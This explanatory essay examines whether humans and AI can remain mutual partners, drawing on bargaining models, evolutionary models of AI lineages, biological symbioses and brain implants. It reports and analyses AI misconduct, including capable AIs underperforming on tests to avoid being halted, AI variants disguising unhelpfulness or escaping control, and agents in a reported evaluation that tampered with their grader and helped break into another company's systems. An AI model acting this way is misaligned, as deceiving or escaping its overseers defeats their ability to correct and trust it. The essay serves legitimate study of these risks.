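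Even then, a deal that suits both sides is only possible, and they may settle on a worse one. The outcome depends on the disagreement point, or how humans would do if talks failed, and on bargaining power, which covers such things as patience and speed. Mohseni uses a standard solution from the mathematician John Nash, in which the two sides settle on the split that maximizes the product of their gains over disagreement, weighted by bargaining power. Suppose that failed talks would cost humans half their baseline and leave them with about 0.32. The formulas then give these results:

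| AI's independence (θ) | Largest share the AI could give without losing | Human payoff with equal bargaining power | Human payoff if the AI has overwhelming power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| 1 | none | 0.32 | 0.32 |

With equal bargaining power, humans fall below their earlier 0.63 once independence rises slightly above 0.6. At 0.7, some deals would still leave both sides better off than they would be alone, but equal bargainers don't reach one.

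People do worse in the last column, where an AI with overwhelming bargaining power gives them only the tenth that keeps them working. That leaves them with 1 − *e*^(−0.5), or about 0.39, which they accept because refusing would leave them with 0.32. They get no more than this even if the AI can produce nothing without them.

Mohseni tested 16,384 combinations of parameter values in the model. In 62 percent of them, the AI depended on humans enough for a deal to benefit both sides, but if the AI didn't care about humans, the two sides reached such a deal in only 37 percent. These figures depend on the ranges he chose and aren't probabilities. They do show that bargaining power accounts for much of the failure to reach such deals, even while the AI still needs humans.

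Competition between AI systems would help people for a while. If several systems competed for human partners, they would bid the human share up to 1 − θ, the full value of people's cooperation. But that value shrinks to nothing as independence approaches 1, however many bidders there are. Copies of a single model might also bargain as one party instead of competing.

### When the AI needs nothing

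Once the AI is fully independent, leaving land to people means giving up land it could use. In the model, it will leave them enough only if they can hurt it or if it cares about them.

People can hurt the AI enough to secure the share they need if it would lose more than that share when talks break down. In the example, they would have to be able to destroy more than a fifth of what it could produce. Mohseni doesn't count this as mutualism, since the AI would be better off if humans didn't exist. The threat also weakens over time as the AI becomes more capable. Damage worth 3 units of output is 30 percent of what an AI with a capability of 10 can produce, but only 3 percent for an AI with a capability of 100.

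The more capable the AI is, the more weight it must put on the human payoff before it will leave people a fifth of the resources. This weight is its alignment, α, and the weight on its own goal is 1 − α. At a capability of 10, leaving people that fifth reduces the AI's output by 2 units and gives people a payoff of 0.63. This is worthwhile to the AI only if α × 0.63 is greater than (1 − α) × 2, so α has to be above about 0.76. At a capability of 100, the AI loses 20 units and α has to be above 0.97. These minimums hold however the two sides bargain. If the AI has overwhelming bargaining power, the requirements rise to about 0.84 and 0.98, because it then stops giving up land as soon as the next bit is worth more to it than to people.

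An alignment value of 0.97 depends on the units chosen for the two payoffs, so it doesn't mean "97 percent aligned" in the everyday sense. Mohseni relies only on the trend that, in any units, the required alignment approaches 1 as each unit of resources becomes ever more valuable to the AI compared with its value to people. A single caring AI would not be enough, because competition among AI systems could favour less caring ones.

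### Undercutting and broken promises

So far "humans" have bargained as one party, which overstates their bargaining power. Suppose two identical groups can each supply the labour that an AI needs, and each would get 0.32 without a deal. If one group asks for a payoff of 0.60, the other can ask for 0.59 and take the work. They keep undercutting each other until the payoff falls to 0.32 and neither gains anything from working for the AI. This happens even if the AI badly needs the labour, because either group can supply it.

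Leverage therefore belongs to whoever controls something the AI cannot get elsewhere, such as the supply of advanced chips. Mohseni models a case in which an elite of 5 percent of the population controls what the AI depends on. The elite stays above its baseline until the AI's independence passes 0.92, even if the AI doesn't care about anyone. At an independence of only 0.5, everyone else needs an AI with an alignment of about 0.81 to stay above their baseline. That gap comes from his assumption that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. If the majority matched the elite on both, it would need no alignment at an independence of 0.5. A union of all the suppliers could give people some of the elite's strength, but it would have to hold together across countries that are now competing to build AI.

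Trade can also depend on promises that the stronger partner may not keep. Suppose an AI with a capability of 10 depends on people completely, and the two sides have equal bargaining power. Humans get a payoff of 0.84, and the AI produces about 6.4 units. People can still stop the AI from developing further, but if they don't, its capability will rise to 100 and it will no longer need them. The AI could promise them 40 percent of the resources permanently in return for letting it develop. If it kept that promise, their payoff would rise to 0.86 and the AI would produce 60 units.

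Both sides would be far better off with that deal than with a halt, but people have no reason to believe the offer. When the time comes, the AI will lose output on everything it hands over, and people will have no way to force it to keep the deal. If they expect to end up with 0.32, they will halt the AI now. Theorists of war call this a commitment problem and use it to explain why a declining power may attack a rising one that would prefer peace.

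This can get worse if the AI cares somewhat about people. In one analysis, Mohseni calculated how often people would halt development when both sides could have gained from continuing. They would do so in 65 percent of the future situations he tried if the AI didn't care about them at all, and in 86 percent if its alignment was 0.8. The rate rises because a moderately aligned AI already treats people well, which gives them more to lose later. The problem disappeared only once alignment was above about 0.995.

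The remedy is a mechanism that binds the AI to its promise. Mohseni argues that people should set it up while they can still halt development, because they must bargain over its terms too and will get worse ones as the AI grows stronger. The mechanism would also have to keep binding an AI that may later outthink whoever enforces it, and nobody has shown how to do that.

People would also have to know when to halt. If they stop any AI they find to be highly capable, a capable AI has a reason to do badly on tests, even if it is well aligned and only wants to continue. Mohseni shows that where AIs lose little by hiding their capability and highly capable systems aren't too common, all the highly capable ones will hide, so the tests won't reveal which ones are dangerous. He advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone.

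### Which assumptions the result needs

Mohseni assumes that AI will become independent of people and proves what follows. He also assumes that as AI grows more capable, its bargaining power will increase, people will have more to lose from conflict, and the damage people can threaten will shrink relative to AI's output. These assumptions are plausible for an AI that people no longer control, but his model does not establish them.

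His standard also requires more than survival. Humans who fall from 0.63 to 0.39 are worse off than before AI, but the model doesn't specify a level at which they die. How they fare when trade ends depends on how much they lose if talks fail, which is another number he chooses. If that loss is one half, an AI that needed nothing from people would leave them poorer but alive. Only a loss close to the whole baseline would support the claim that people need a partnership to survive. The model is therefore much better evidence that trade won't protect people's standard of living than that they will die without it.

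The requirement for near-perfect alignment also depends on the assumption that the AI's goals are insatiable. An AI that wanted only to complete some fixed project would have little use for the last fifth of the world's resources. Mohseni reran his calculations with goals whose value doesn't grow with capability, looking at the cases where people were weakest, with high independence, high losses from conflict and a powerful AI. The typical alignment required fell from 0.98 to 0.51, and no case needed as much as 0.9. He accepts that the assumption could be false and hopes that people will learn to build AI with satiable goals while they still have leverage. But people already give AI many open-ended goals, such as making money or advancing science.

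Another reply is that growth will shrink the share of resources needed to support people. If human productivity rose to 100, people would need only a hundredth of the resources to live as they did before AI. An AI with no concern for them would still have no reason to give up that share, but one with some concern could do so much more easily. With a capability of 100, the minimum alignment would fall from 0.97 to about 0.61.

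Whether growth helps people depends on where it comes from, though. By leaving people the resources they use, the AI gives up the output it could have got from those resources. If it finds a new planet's worth of materials, people's share of the total shrinks, but the farmland they live on would be worth just as much to it as before. Their position improves only if they can live on less land and energy, or if the AI comes to value extra resources less. Mohseni notes that technology can reduce what people need only up to a point, since they still have to eat.

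The last reply is that AI may never become fully independent, because new work for humans keeps appearing. Smith points out that nobody in 1950 was a digital media marketer or a dance therapist, and that human jobs have become more varied through centuries of automation. Korinek and Suh answer that new jobs are mostly new combinations of old abilities. Their example is prompt engineering, or writing instructions for AI, which involves deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the result and judging whether to try again. People did all of these things long before chatbots. An AI that had mastered the basic abilities could do the new jobs as soon as they appeared.

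People may stay useful for longer than their individual abilities suggest, because they can combine those abilities in teams. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) gives the example of a coder who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer who scores the reverse. Because a firm's weaker skill limits its competence, either one alone has a competence of only 1.8. A team with equal numbers of both averages 5 on each skill and has a competence of 5. An AI that scored 4 on both skills would be more competent than any member of the team but less competent than the team as a whole, if it were no better at coordinating.

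That advantage lasts only until the AI scores above 5 or copies of it learn to work together better than people do. Imas and colleagues report that today's AI agents are still poor at coordinating, but see no reason why copies of one model should keep the human limits, since the copies can share everything they know without loss. Firms can also copy a model for the price of the computing, so once a model has a skill, that skill no longer earns extra pay for being rare. Under Mohseni's condition, people need more than some leftover work. If they needed a fifth of the resources to match life before AI, their contribution would have to stay above a fifth of everything the AI produces, even as the AI got better at their jobs.

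## What biology and evolutionary models say about unequal partners

In Mohseni's bargaining model, an AI that no longer needs people has no reason to trade with them. Biology seems more reassuring, because some very unequal partners have stayed together for more than a billion years. How reassuring these cases are depends on why the weaker partner remained in each one and what happened when the stronger partner found a substitute.

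### A host that found a substitute

Mitochondria, which release energy from food in almost all complex cells, descend from bacteria that another cell took in. Most of their genes moved into the host cell's nucleus, which, as Mohseni points out, put the host in control. According to *A mitochondrion-free eukaryote contains proteins capable of import*, the host makes more than 95 percent of a mitochondrion's proteins and transports them inside. Mitochondria and almost all complex cells need each other to survive.

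The known exceptions belong to a group of single-celled organisms that includes *Monocercomonoides*, which lives in animals' guts, where oxygen is scarce. *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria* describes the sequencing of its genome and reports that a search for mitochondrial proteins found none. Nobody had ever seen a mitochondrion in it under an electron microscope either.

Other cells that live with little oxygen usually keep at least a shrunken mitochondrion, partly because mitochondria help make iron-sulfur clusters, small structures that many essential proteins contain. *Monocercomonoides* makes these clusters with machinery that its ancestors picked up from bacteria. *Fe–S cluster assembly in the supergroup Excavata* infers that they acquired this machinery before losing their mitochondria, because the organism's closest relative has similar machinery and still has a reduced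 mitochondrion. *Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria* compared genomes and found that all three species studied in *Monocercomonoides*' group had lost their mitochondria. It dated the loss to about 100 million years ago.

The relative of *Monocercomonoides* kept its mitochondrion even after it had a substitute for one of the mitochondrion's functions, presumably because the mitochondrion still performed others. By analogy, an AI that learned to make its own chips might still need people to mine the quartz. But *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion once it could do without it altogether, even though the partnership was very old.

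### Nodules, herds and tractors

Legumes feed *Rhizobium* bacteria in return for nitrogen. A bacterium that took the food but supplied no nitrogen would have more energy to multiply, and in 2003 Toby Kiers and colleagues tested what keeps such cheats from taking over. They kept soybean root nodules, the swellings where the bacteria live, in an atmosphere with almost no nitrogen, so the bacteria could supply almost none. The bacteria reproduced only about half as much as usual, apparently because the plants had cut their oxygen supply.

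Biologists call this a sanction. Mohseni notes that it requires leverage, which the plant has because the bacteria in a nodule live on what it supplies. People are in roughly the same position as the plant for as long as AI depends on them for chips and power. A sanction keeps a partner cooperating, but it doesn't make the partner necessary. Legumes in well-fertilized soil form fewer nodules because they can get nitrogen from the soil without feeding bacteria.

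Domestication is a more one-sided relationship. People decide when chickens breed and when they die, but biologists can still count domestication as a mutualism because both sides multiply. There are far more chickens than there ever were wild jungle fowl.

American horses had the same arrangement, and it gave them little protection. According to official counts, the number of horses and mules on US farms fell from about 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960, after tractors and trucks took over their work. The horses were as strong as ever, but their owners bred fewer replacements and sold many of the old animals for slaughter. Most American horses now belong to people who ride them, race them or just like having them.

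Mohseni concludes from cases like these that a weak partner persists either because the stronger partner still needs its work or because the stronger partner controls its reproduction. The second reason is weaker than he suggests, since horse owners controlled breeding completely and used that control to have fewer horses. Control determined how the horses lived, but their numbers depended on whether people needed or liked them. So if people became AI's domesticated animals, their survival would still depend on whether the AI had a reason to keep them.

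### Helping people as insurance

Lo and Zhao work out when natural selection would favour AI systems that help people. Selfish AI systems also benefit when people are healthier and richer, so a helpful lineage needs an advantage of its own. Lo and Zhao find one in the way AI systems fail.

The evolutionary analysis follows lineages, families of AI systems that share a model or a training recipe. In each cycle of training and deployment, which lasts a few months to a year, the systems earn money and attention that make more copies possible. A system can put all its resources into copying, or it can use a fraction *c* of them for something useful to people, such as public health. Helping therefore slows a lineage's growth in normal times.

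But AI systems that share software and data centres can all fail at once, and people can then choose which ones to repair. If people favour those that have helped them, a lineage with some helpful members will recover, while a purely selfish one may not. Helping takes resources, but in this case it also protects the lineage against a shared failure.

The arithmetic is simplest if people always pick the right systems and AI cannot repair itself. Let *f* be the share of a lineage's systems that help people, and *p* the chance of a shared failure in each cycle. A selfish system leaves *m* copies in a normal cycle, and people restore *h*ₕ copies for each system they choose to help after a failure. The lineage multiplies by *m*(1 − *fc*) in a normal cycle and by *fh*ₕ after a failure. Because growth compounds, the lineage that wins in the long run is the one with the highest average logarithm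 of growth:

*p* log(*fh*ₕ) + (1 − *p*) log(*m*(1 − *fc*)).

A lineage's long-run growth is highest when *f* = *p*/*c*. If the chance of failure (*p*) is 2 percent and helping reduces growth by 10 percent (*c*), *f* is 0.2. A lineage that never helped would outgrow all the others until the first failure, then disappear. One that always helped would lose a tenth of its growth in every normal cycle to protect itself against a failure that happens about once in fifty cycles.

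People make mistakes, though, and AI may be able to do some of its own repairs. When repair is the only thing people offer, selection favours

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/*r* − (1 − *p*)(*h*ₐ/*h*ₕ)/*r*,

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. Here *s* is people's accuracy: they restore a helpful system with probability *s* and a selfish one with probability 1 − *s*. The gap between those probabilities is *r* = 2*s* − 1. The AI's capacity to repair itself is *h*ₐ, measured in copies per system like the human capacity *h*ₕ. The second term subtracts for the repairs that selfish systems get by mistake, and the third for those that AI can do without people.

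| People's accuracy | AI self-repair, as a fraction of human repair capacity | Share of helpful behaviour that selection favours |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 0 | 0.20 |
| 95 percent | 0 | 0.15 |
| about 86 percent | 0 | 0 |
| 100 percent | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100 percent | about 0.20 | 0 |
| 95 percent | about 0.13 | 0 |

The incentive is fragile because a selfish lineage that recovers poorly will still survive if it receives a few mistaken repairs or can repair itself a little.

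These figures also assume that each system in a lineage acts independently, so that some can help while others don't. If all of them behave alike, as copies of one model might, that mix is impossible, and selection favours either constant help or none. By Lo and Zhao's formula for that case, people would have to be right about 99.4 percent of the time for selection to favour constant help in this example. The upper limit also depends on the length of a cycle. If cycles were half as long, the chance of failure in each would be about 1 percent, and with the same 10 percent cost the limit would fall from 0.2 to 0.1.

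People can do much better by rewarding helpful systems in normal times too. Suppose they give the systems they judge helpful extra resources worth a fraction *B* of a system's normal yield. Selection then favours constant help when *rB* is at least *c*. The bonus needed is about 11 percent at 95 percent accuracy, and about 14 percent at 86 percent accuracy, where repair alone achieves almost nothing. This is the most encouraging result in the paper. Customers already do something similar when they pay for AI that is useful to them, but what is useful to a customer may not be what keeps people in general alive.

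### How the incentive wears away

Helping people works as insurance for an AI lineage only while the lineage depends on humans for repair. If it can also spend resources on its own repair technology, selection favours whichever option provides more repair for the same resources. Once self-repair provides more, helpful behaviour drops to zero all at once. The lineage still spends resources on insurance, but people no longer benefit from it.

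A growing AI population can have the same effect without any new technology. If AI's capacity for self-repair starts at 5 percent of what people can provide for each system, and people judge perfectly, the favoured share of helpful behaviour in the running example is about 0.15. If the number of systems then quadruples but people can do no more repairs in total, the human repair available to each system falls by three quarters. Self-repair then equals 20 percent of what people can provide for each system, and the favoured share falls to almost nothing.

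People may also stop choosing AI systems carefully, because checking what the systems do takes effort and everyone benefits from well-behaved AI whether or not they helped check it. In Lo and Zhao's simple model, people who check have slightly fewer descendants than people who don't, and if the benefits are entirely shared, checking dies out. The same free-rider problem can arise among real people, even though the habit of checking isn't inherited. The model leaves out the usual remedy, which is to make everyone pay for inspectors through taxes.

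### Some help, but not enough

Natural selection could go on favouring some help and people could still die out. In the model, the human population grows at the rate

γ + Λ[*f*β₊ − (1 − *f*)β₋],

where γ is its growth rate without AI, β₊ is the benefit from helpful AI activity and β₋ is the harm from selfish activity. Λ is the influence of AI, which rises as AI systems become more numerous relative to people.

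If help does as much good as selfish activity does harm, and AI's influence can grow without limit, people need *f* to be at least 0.5. Selection in the running example produces at most 0.2, because that amount best protects the lineages, and it does not depend on what people need. For 0.2 to be enough, a unit of help would have to do at least four times as much good as a unit of selfish activity does harm.

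Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 combinations of parameter values to see how often selection would favour enough help. It did so in 2.4 percent of them, even with no self-repair, and in 36 percent when they added a reward of 20 percent in normal times. The parameter ranges are illustrative guesses, so neither number is a probability of survival, but the difference suggests that rewards matter a great deal.

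In the model, too little help from AI leads to human extinction if AI can keep growing, and outgrow people, without human repair. If AI cannot repair itself at all, a fall in human numbers leaves fewer people to do repairs, so each shared failure destroys more of the AI population. The smaller AI population then does less harm, and human numbers can recover. In one simulation, selection favours helpful behaviour only a fifth of the time, and the two populations fall and recover in turn. Lo and Zhao prove that human numbers cannot dwindle to zero under these conditions.

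This protects people less than it seems to. The proof treats population as a continuous quantity, so the equations let it recover even from levels so low that a few scattered survivors never would. The model also has AI harm people gradually, by slowing population growth. An AI that released an engineered virus might kill everyone before the next failure, even if that failure then destroyed the AI too. The result is therefore better evidence about slow displacement than about a sudden attack.

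If AI has some capacity for self-repair, the outcome can depend on luck. Lo and Zhao ran one set of starting conditions through 1,000 random sequences of failures, assuming that more people can do more repairs. In 52 percent of the runs, the human population grew quickly enough for selection to favour sufficient help within ten human generations. In one such run, AI suffered five shared failures during the first human generation, which gave the human population time to grow. In a run with only one early failure, AI multiplied too fast, and the human population declined towards zero.

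### Penalties, disguise and escape

People could also penalize unhelpful systems, and Mohseni calculates how large the penalty would have to be. In his model, AI variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep. A helpful variant leaves people a share *x*, while an unhelpful one keeps everything. Monitors catch an unhelpful variant with probability *q* and take away a fraction σ of its resources. Unhelpful variants spread if the expected penalty, σ*q*, is less than *x*. If helpful variants give up a fifth of their resources and monitors catch half of the unhelpful ones, the penalty has to be at least 40 percent of a caught variant's resources.

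AI systems might do much of the monitoring, which would then weaken as unhelpful variants spread. Suppose monitors catch 80 percent of offenders when the whole population is helpful, and the penalty is half of an offender's resources. The expected penalty then starts at 40 percent, twice what helpful AIs give up. Unhelpful variants die out if they make up less than half of the population and take over if they make up more. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch.

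Very heavy penalties can favour AI that only pretends to help, according to Lo and Zhao. They add two further kinds of AI, one that gives up some growth to look helpful without being so and one that escapes by copying itself outside the channels people control. If real help reduces a system's growth by 10 percent, disguise by 15 percent and escape by 20 percent, and inspectors misjudge one system in ten, then selfish systems still grow fastest with a penalty of 10 percent. At 30 percent, helpful systems do. At 90 percent, misjudgements leave helpful systems with only about 82 percent of normal growth, while disguised ones keep 85 percent. Helpful systems grow fastest only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 percent.

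AI systems have already tried both disguise and escape. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 AI agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them took part in breaking into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This behaviour appeared without breeding the agents over many cycles of penalties, so selection would be able to act on it from the start.

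In Chakraborty's simulations, well-chosen governance led to stable coexistence with almost no domination, while too little or too much governance could leave one side dominant or keep the benefits low. But the equations assume that humans and AI keep supplying each other, which would no longer hold if AI became self-sufficient.

### Two partners becoming one

Partners' interests can diverge as long as they reproduce separately. A few times in the history of life, independent organisms have become parts of a single new one, which then survived or died as a whole. Biologists call this a major evolutionary transition. One such transition produced cells with mitochondria, and another produced multicellular animals.

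Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, ask whether growing interdependence could turn humans and AI into a single evolutionary individual. *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, reports that they think the answer depends heavily on governance. According to an announcement of their paper on idw, a German science news service, many of life's great transitions reduced the autonomy of the parts that combined but produced more complex and stable forms.

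*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes how selection could act on a human and an AI as a unit. This can happen only if children inherit the pairing, which Rainey suggests would require only copying the algorithms from the parents' AI devices to their children's. Families whose AI helped them thrive would then leave more descendants, and their AI would leave more copies. Cultural practices could bring this about without any change in human biology.

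An AI inherited this way would have a strong stake in people's success, because if it could multiply only through one family's children, it would do badly when the family did. Mitochondria, which usually pass from mother to child, are in that position. *Wolbachia*, an insect parasite, also passes from mother to offspring, but it sometimes kills its host's sons, because only daughters can pass it on. The stake also largely disappears if the AI has another way to spread, as today's chatbots do. A company offers the same model to everyone, so one family's success has almost no effect on how many copies exist.

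Rainey's more recent work covers how to recognize such a transition. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* explains that human-AI systems would have to vary, reproduce and pass on their organization, so that selection could act on the combination. Everyday reliance on AI doesn't meet that standard.

The Santa Fe Institute's working group on symbiogenesis has also taken up the idea of fusion. Its four organizers borrowed the concept from biology because AI systems share qualities such as learning and agency with living things. Two of the organizers are from Google, which paid for part of the group's meeting. James Evans, one of the four, thinks the concept could refresh "increasingly stale perspectives" on regulating AI. The group plans a position paper, and some members are seeking money to study hybrid "centaur" systems of humans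 and machines. So far the group has offered a way of thinking about fusion but hasn't tested whether it is likely.

If humans and AI fused, either partner could also end up in the mitochondrion's role. The human part might remain in the merged being only by losing most of what would let it live alone. Even then, the case of *Monocercomonoides* suggests that a later substitute could displace it.

### Breeding machines on purpose

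The comparison with biology is limited because developers design AI and decide which models to copy, whereas nobody designed the mitochondrion. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents take more control of it. They grant that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but they think it looks more like domestication. They therefore reject the argument that AI will acquire the drives for self-preservation and dominance that evolution gave wild animals. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry argues that evolving AI need not become selfish, because the outcome depends on which traits are favoured and who decides what gets copied.

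In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. They too expect that AI could bring a major evolutionary transition, but they mean it as a warning. Szathmáry, who helped to develop the idea of major transitions, fears one in which AI will "replace or at least dominate humans" (quoted in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*).

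Müller and his co-authors don't think breeding AI is safe either. Farmers bred animals for traits, such as producing more milk, that didn't help the animals escape, but developers select AI for intelligence, which could make it better at deceiving people and getting away. Any imperfect attempt to control reproduction also favours whatever escapes the control, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. And a system doesn't have to be cleverer than its victims to exploit them, since the rabies virus manipulates mammals without any intelligence.

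Boudry replied that they had overstated how close this danger is. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that people can judge increasingly complex systems only by their behaviour, and that behavioural tests may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. They also point out that AI systems have already copied themselves without permission by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that this ability didn't come from evolution, but say it could let systems reproduce outside human control.

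Boudry's point limits how far the evolutionary models apply to the present. A developer who wants a helpful model can train one directly, without waiting for a shared failure to eliminate the selfish ones, and can withdraw a harmful model even if it is spreading fast. Lo and Zhao accept that their model leaves out the organizations through which selection on AI now works. But those organizations compete with one another, so they select partly for what sells.

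Under premise 2, people eventually lose control over which systems reproduce, and the helpfulness that developers bred must then persist without that control. Lo and Zhao calculate how fast it would fade. If people repair all systems alike, helping reduces a system's reproduction by 5 percent per cycle, and 50 AI cycles fit into one human generation, the ratio of fully helpful to selfish systems falls by more than 90 percent in that generation. If people still favour helpful systems when making repairs, the decline can be far slower. In three simulated cases, helpful behaviour averaged at least 87 percent of all behaviour during the first human generation. It typically took between 12 and 45 generations to come close to its long-run level, which was below 50 percent in every case.

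Careful breeding might therefore give people several centuries. But in those simulations AI changes only as some existing types outgrow others. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research notes that evolving AI could also improve itself by design, without waiting for useful mutations, and a superintelligence that could redesign its successors might take only one cycle to stop helping people.

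## Joining brains to machines

Rainey's route to a combined being would take generations, because it depends on children inheriting their parents' algorithms. Elon Musk and Sam Altman have each argued for a faster route, in which engineers connect living people to AI. In this version of the symbiosis claim, machines will surpass anyone who doesn't join with them.

### The case for merging

Altman's 2017 essay *The Merge* is mainly about conflict. Altman expects superhuman AI to arrive unless people destroy themselves first. Humans and AI would then both want to be the dominant species, and they would fight because only one can be. Altman's solution is for them to become "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". Altman calls this "probably our best-case scenario", but not the only way to survive. Otherwise, humans would be a "biological bootloader" for digital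 intelligence and fade into a side branch of evolution. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main one.

Merging might not end the conflict. Humans already belong to one species and have fought over dominance throughout recorded history. If some people merged with AI, a company or government could still run other AI systems that were not joined to a human, and the merged people would have to deal with those.

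Musk, who founded the brain-implant company Neuralink in 2016, worries more about speed. In an August 2024 interview, published as Fridman's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he said Neuralink's long-term aim is to improve "AI human symbiosis" by speeding up the exchange of information between people and computers. He said even a friendly AI would get bored waiting for a person to finish a sentence. If it communicates at trillions of bits a second and the person at a few, "it's like talking to a tree". In his view, a faster link would let people keep up and so still matter to what happens.

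Some supporters also see merging as the alternative to a ban on advanced AI. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that strict limits would require government surveillance and coercion on an unprecedented scale, and that people will probably accept the technology's risks instead. It includes fusion with machines among the breakthroughs they would then need to keep their grasp on the world.

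Musk still makes the same argument. In a Chinese television interview in September 2026, he said human communication peaks at about 100 bits a second and any technology that speeds it up will improve alignment between people and machines. He conceded that today's implants fall far short of the link he has in mind, according to 快科技's *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026), a Chinese technology report.

Altman's position is less clear. In June 2025 he wrote that "the merge happens slowly", according to TechRadar's *we are past the event horizon*. In May 2026 he posted that OpenAI wants to build tools that "augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them". The Nation (2026) treats the post as an attempt to calm people worried about their jobs and contrasts it with the 2017 essay. The post and the essay are compatible if merging counts as augmentation, though "tools" suggests something a person can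 stop using. In November he and Greg Brockman proposed limits on superintelligence that would rise as human abilities grew, so effective brain implants could in principle justify more capable AI.

### What implants can do

Noland Arbaugh, who has been paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016, received Neuralink's first implant in January 2024. A surgeon removed a circle of his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, a part of the brain that controls movement. Software learns which patterns of brain activity go with which intended movements and turns them into commands for a computer. Arbaugh used to work a screen with a stick in his mouth, but he can now move a cursor by thinking about where he wants it to go. The implant sends signals from his brain to a computer, and any chatbot he uses is still outside his brain, as it is for someone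 with a mouse. Vance therefore exaggerates in *The Merge*, a LIFE magazine story with the same title as Altman's essay, when he writes that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain".

The number of people with Neuralink implants is growing but small. Surgeons in London implanted the device in seven people between October and December 2025, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) counted 21 participants worldwide in January 2026, and by November there were more than 30. Even if the total doubled every year after that, it would take 28 years to reach eight billion people.

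Neuralink is testing three main uses. Participants control cursors and phones, at least one has moved a robotic arm, and people who have lost their speech are trying to get it back. IT之家's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) describes the first speech result. A participant with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, produced 75 words a minute in the first week of use, with about one wrong word in 17. Neuralink plans to recruit only about six people for the study, mainly to check whether the device or the surgery causes harm. Губайловский's *Компания Илона Маска Neuralink показала управление ИИ-агентом Grok с помощью мысли* reports that a participant has also used the system to call up the AI agent Grok by thought, give it a task and phone his wife in a synthetic voice.

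Other groups are at least as far along. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, describes a man who used an implant for two years without researchers present and could work full time. In March 2026 China approved the sale of an implant from the company Neuracle, according to Live in the Future. The implant lets people with spinal cord injuries in the neck move an air-powered glove by thinking about moving their hand.

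Neuralink's device is not yet for sale. In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed the company to start its first pivotal trial, the kind a company needs before it can ask permission to sell a device. Neuralink is now recruiting participants. Silverman, in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, notes that the implant remains experimental and doesn't cure paralysis or ALS.

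All of this restores abilities lost to illness or injury. Musk wants to go further, and told Fridman he would aim to help paralysed people communicate faster than normal ("Let's give people superpowers"). One participant has arguably done so in the narrow task of controlling a cursor, setting a record of 11.32 bits a second, compared with about 8 to 10 for able-bodied people using a mouse. Picking the right square out of a thousand conveys about 10 bits, so the record is equivalent to picking slightly more than one correct square a second.

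Moving a cursor a little faster falls far short of keeping up with superintelligence, and a healthy person would have to accept brain surgery even for that. Musk himself would wait until thousands of people had used implants for years at minimal risk before offering them to people with no medical need. The surgery may become easier. In June 2026, for the first time in its trials, Neuralink inserted its threads through the brain's tough outer membrane, leaving the membrane in place.

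Merge Labs, a startup that Altman co-founded, announced that it would try to connect with neurons using molecules and ultrasound instead of putting electrodes into brain tissue. The blog post *The Merge is a Business Plan* (2026) reports that OpenAI led the company's investment round in January 2026, and calls the deal the "prospectus" for Altman's earlier prophecy. If the approach worked in healthy people, it would remove the biggest practical objection to enhancement, but the company announced a research programme, not a device.

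### Is the link the slow part?

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at Caltech, estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second. A fast typist, for example, produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries about one bit, so typing comes to about 10 bits a second.

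The limit on how fast people process information seems to lie in the brain rather than in slow fingers, which an implant would bypass. Zheng and Meister support this with tasks that don't depend on finger speed. In blindfolded Rubik's cube contests, a competitor studies the cube, puts on the blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 4 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. One of the fastest competitors studied the cube for about five and a half seconds before making a turn, a rate of roughly 12 bits a second, while the eyes take in something like a billion bits a second.

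Social Capital, an investment firm, uses the same two figures to argue for implants. It compares the brain to a computer with a fibre-optic connection coming in and a dial-up modem going out. The comparison works only if the brain has much more to send than the modem can carry. Zheng and Meister think it doesn't. They predict that Musk would communicate with a computer through an implant at about 10 bits a second, and that a telephone would work just as well.

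| Channel | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Neuralink participant producing speech | about 6 |
| Able-bodied person using a mouse | 8 to 10 |
| Fast typist | about 10 |
| Neuralink participant's cursor record | 11.32 |
| Paradromics device in a benchmark test | more than 200 |
| Musk's 2024 forecast for about 2029 | 1,000,000 |
| Computers communicating, by Musk's figure | 1,000,000,000,000 |

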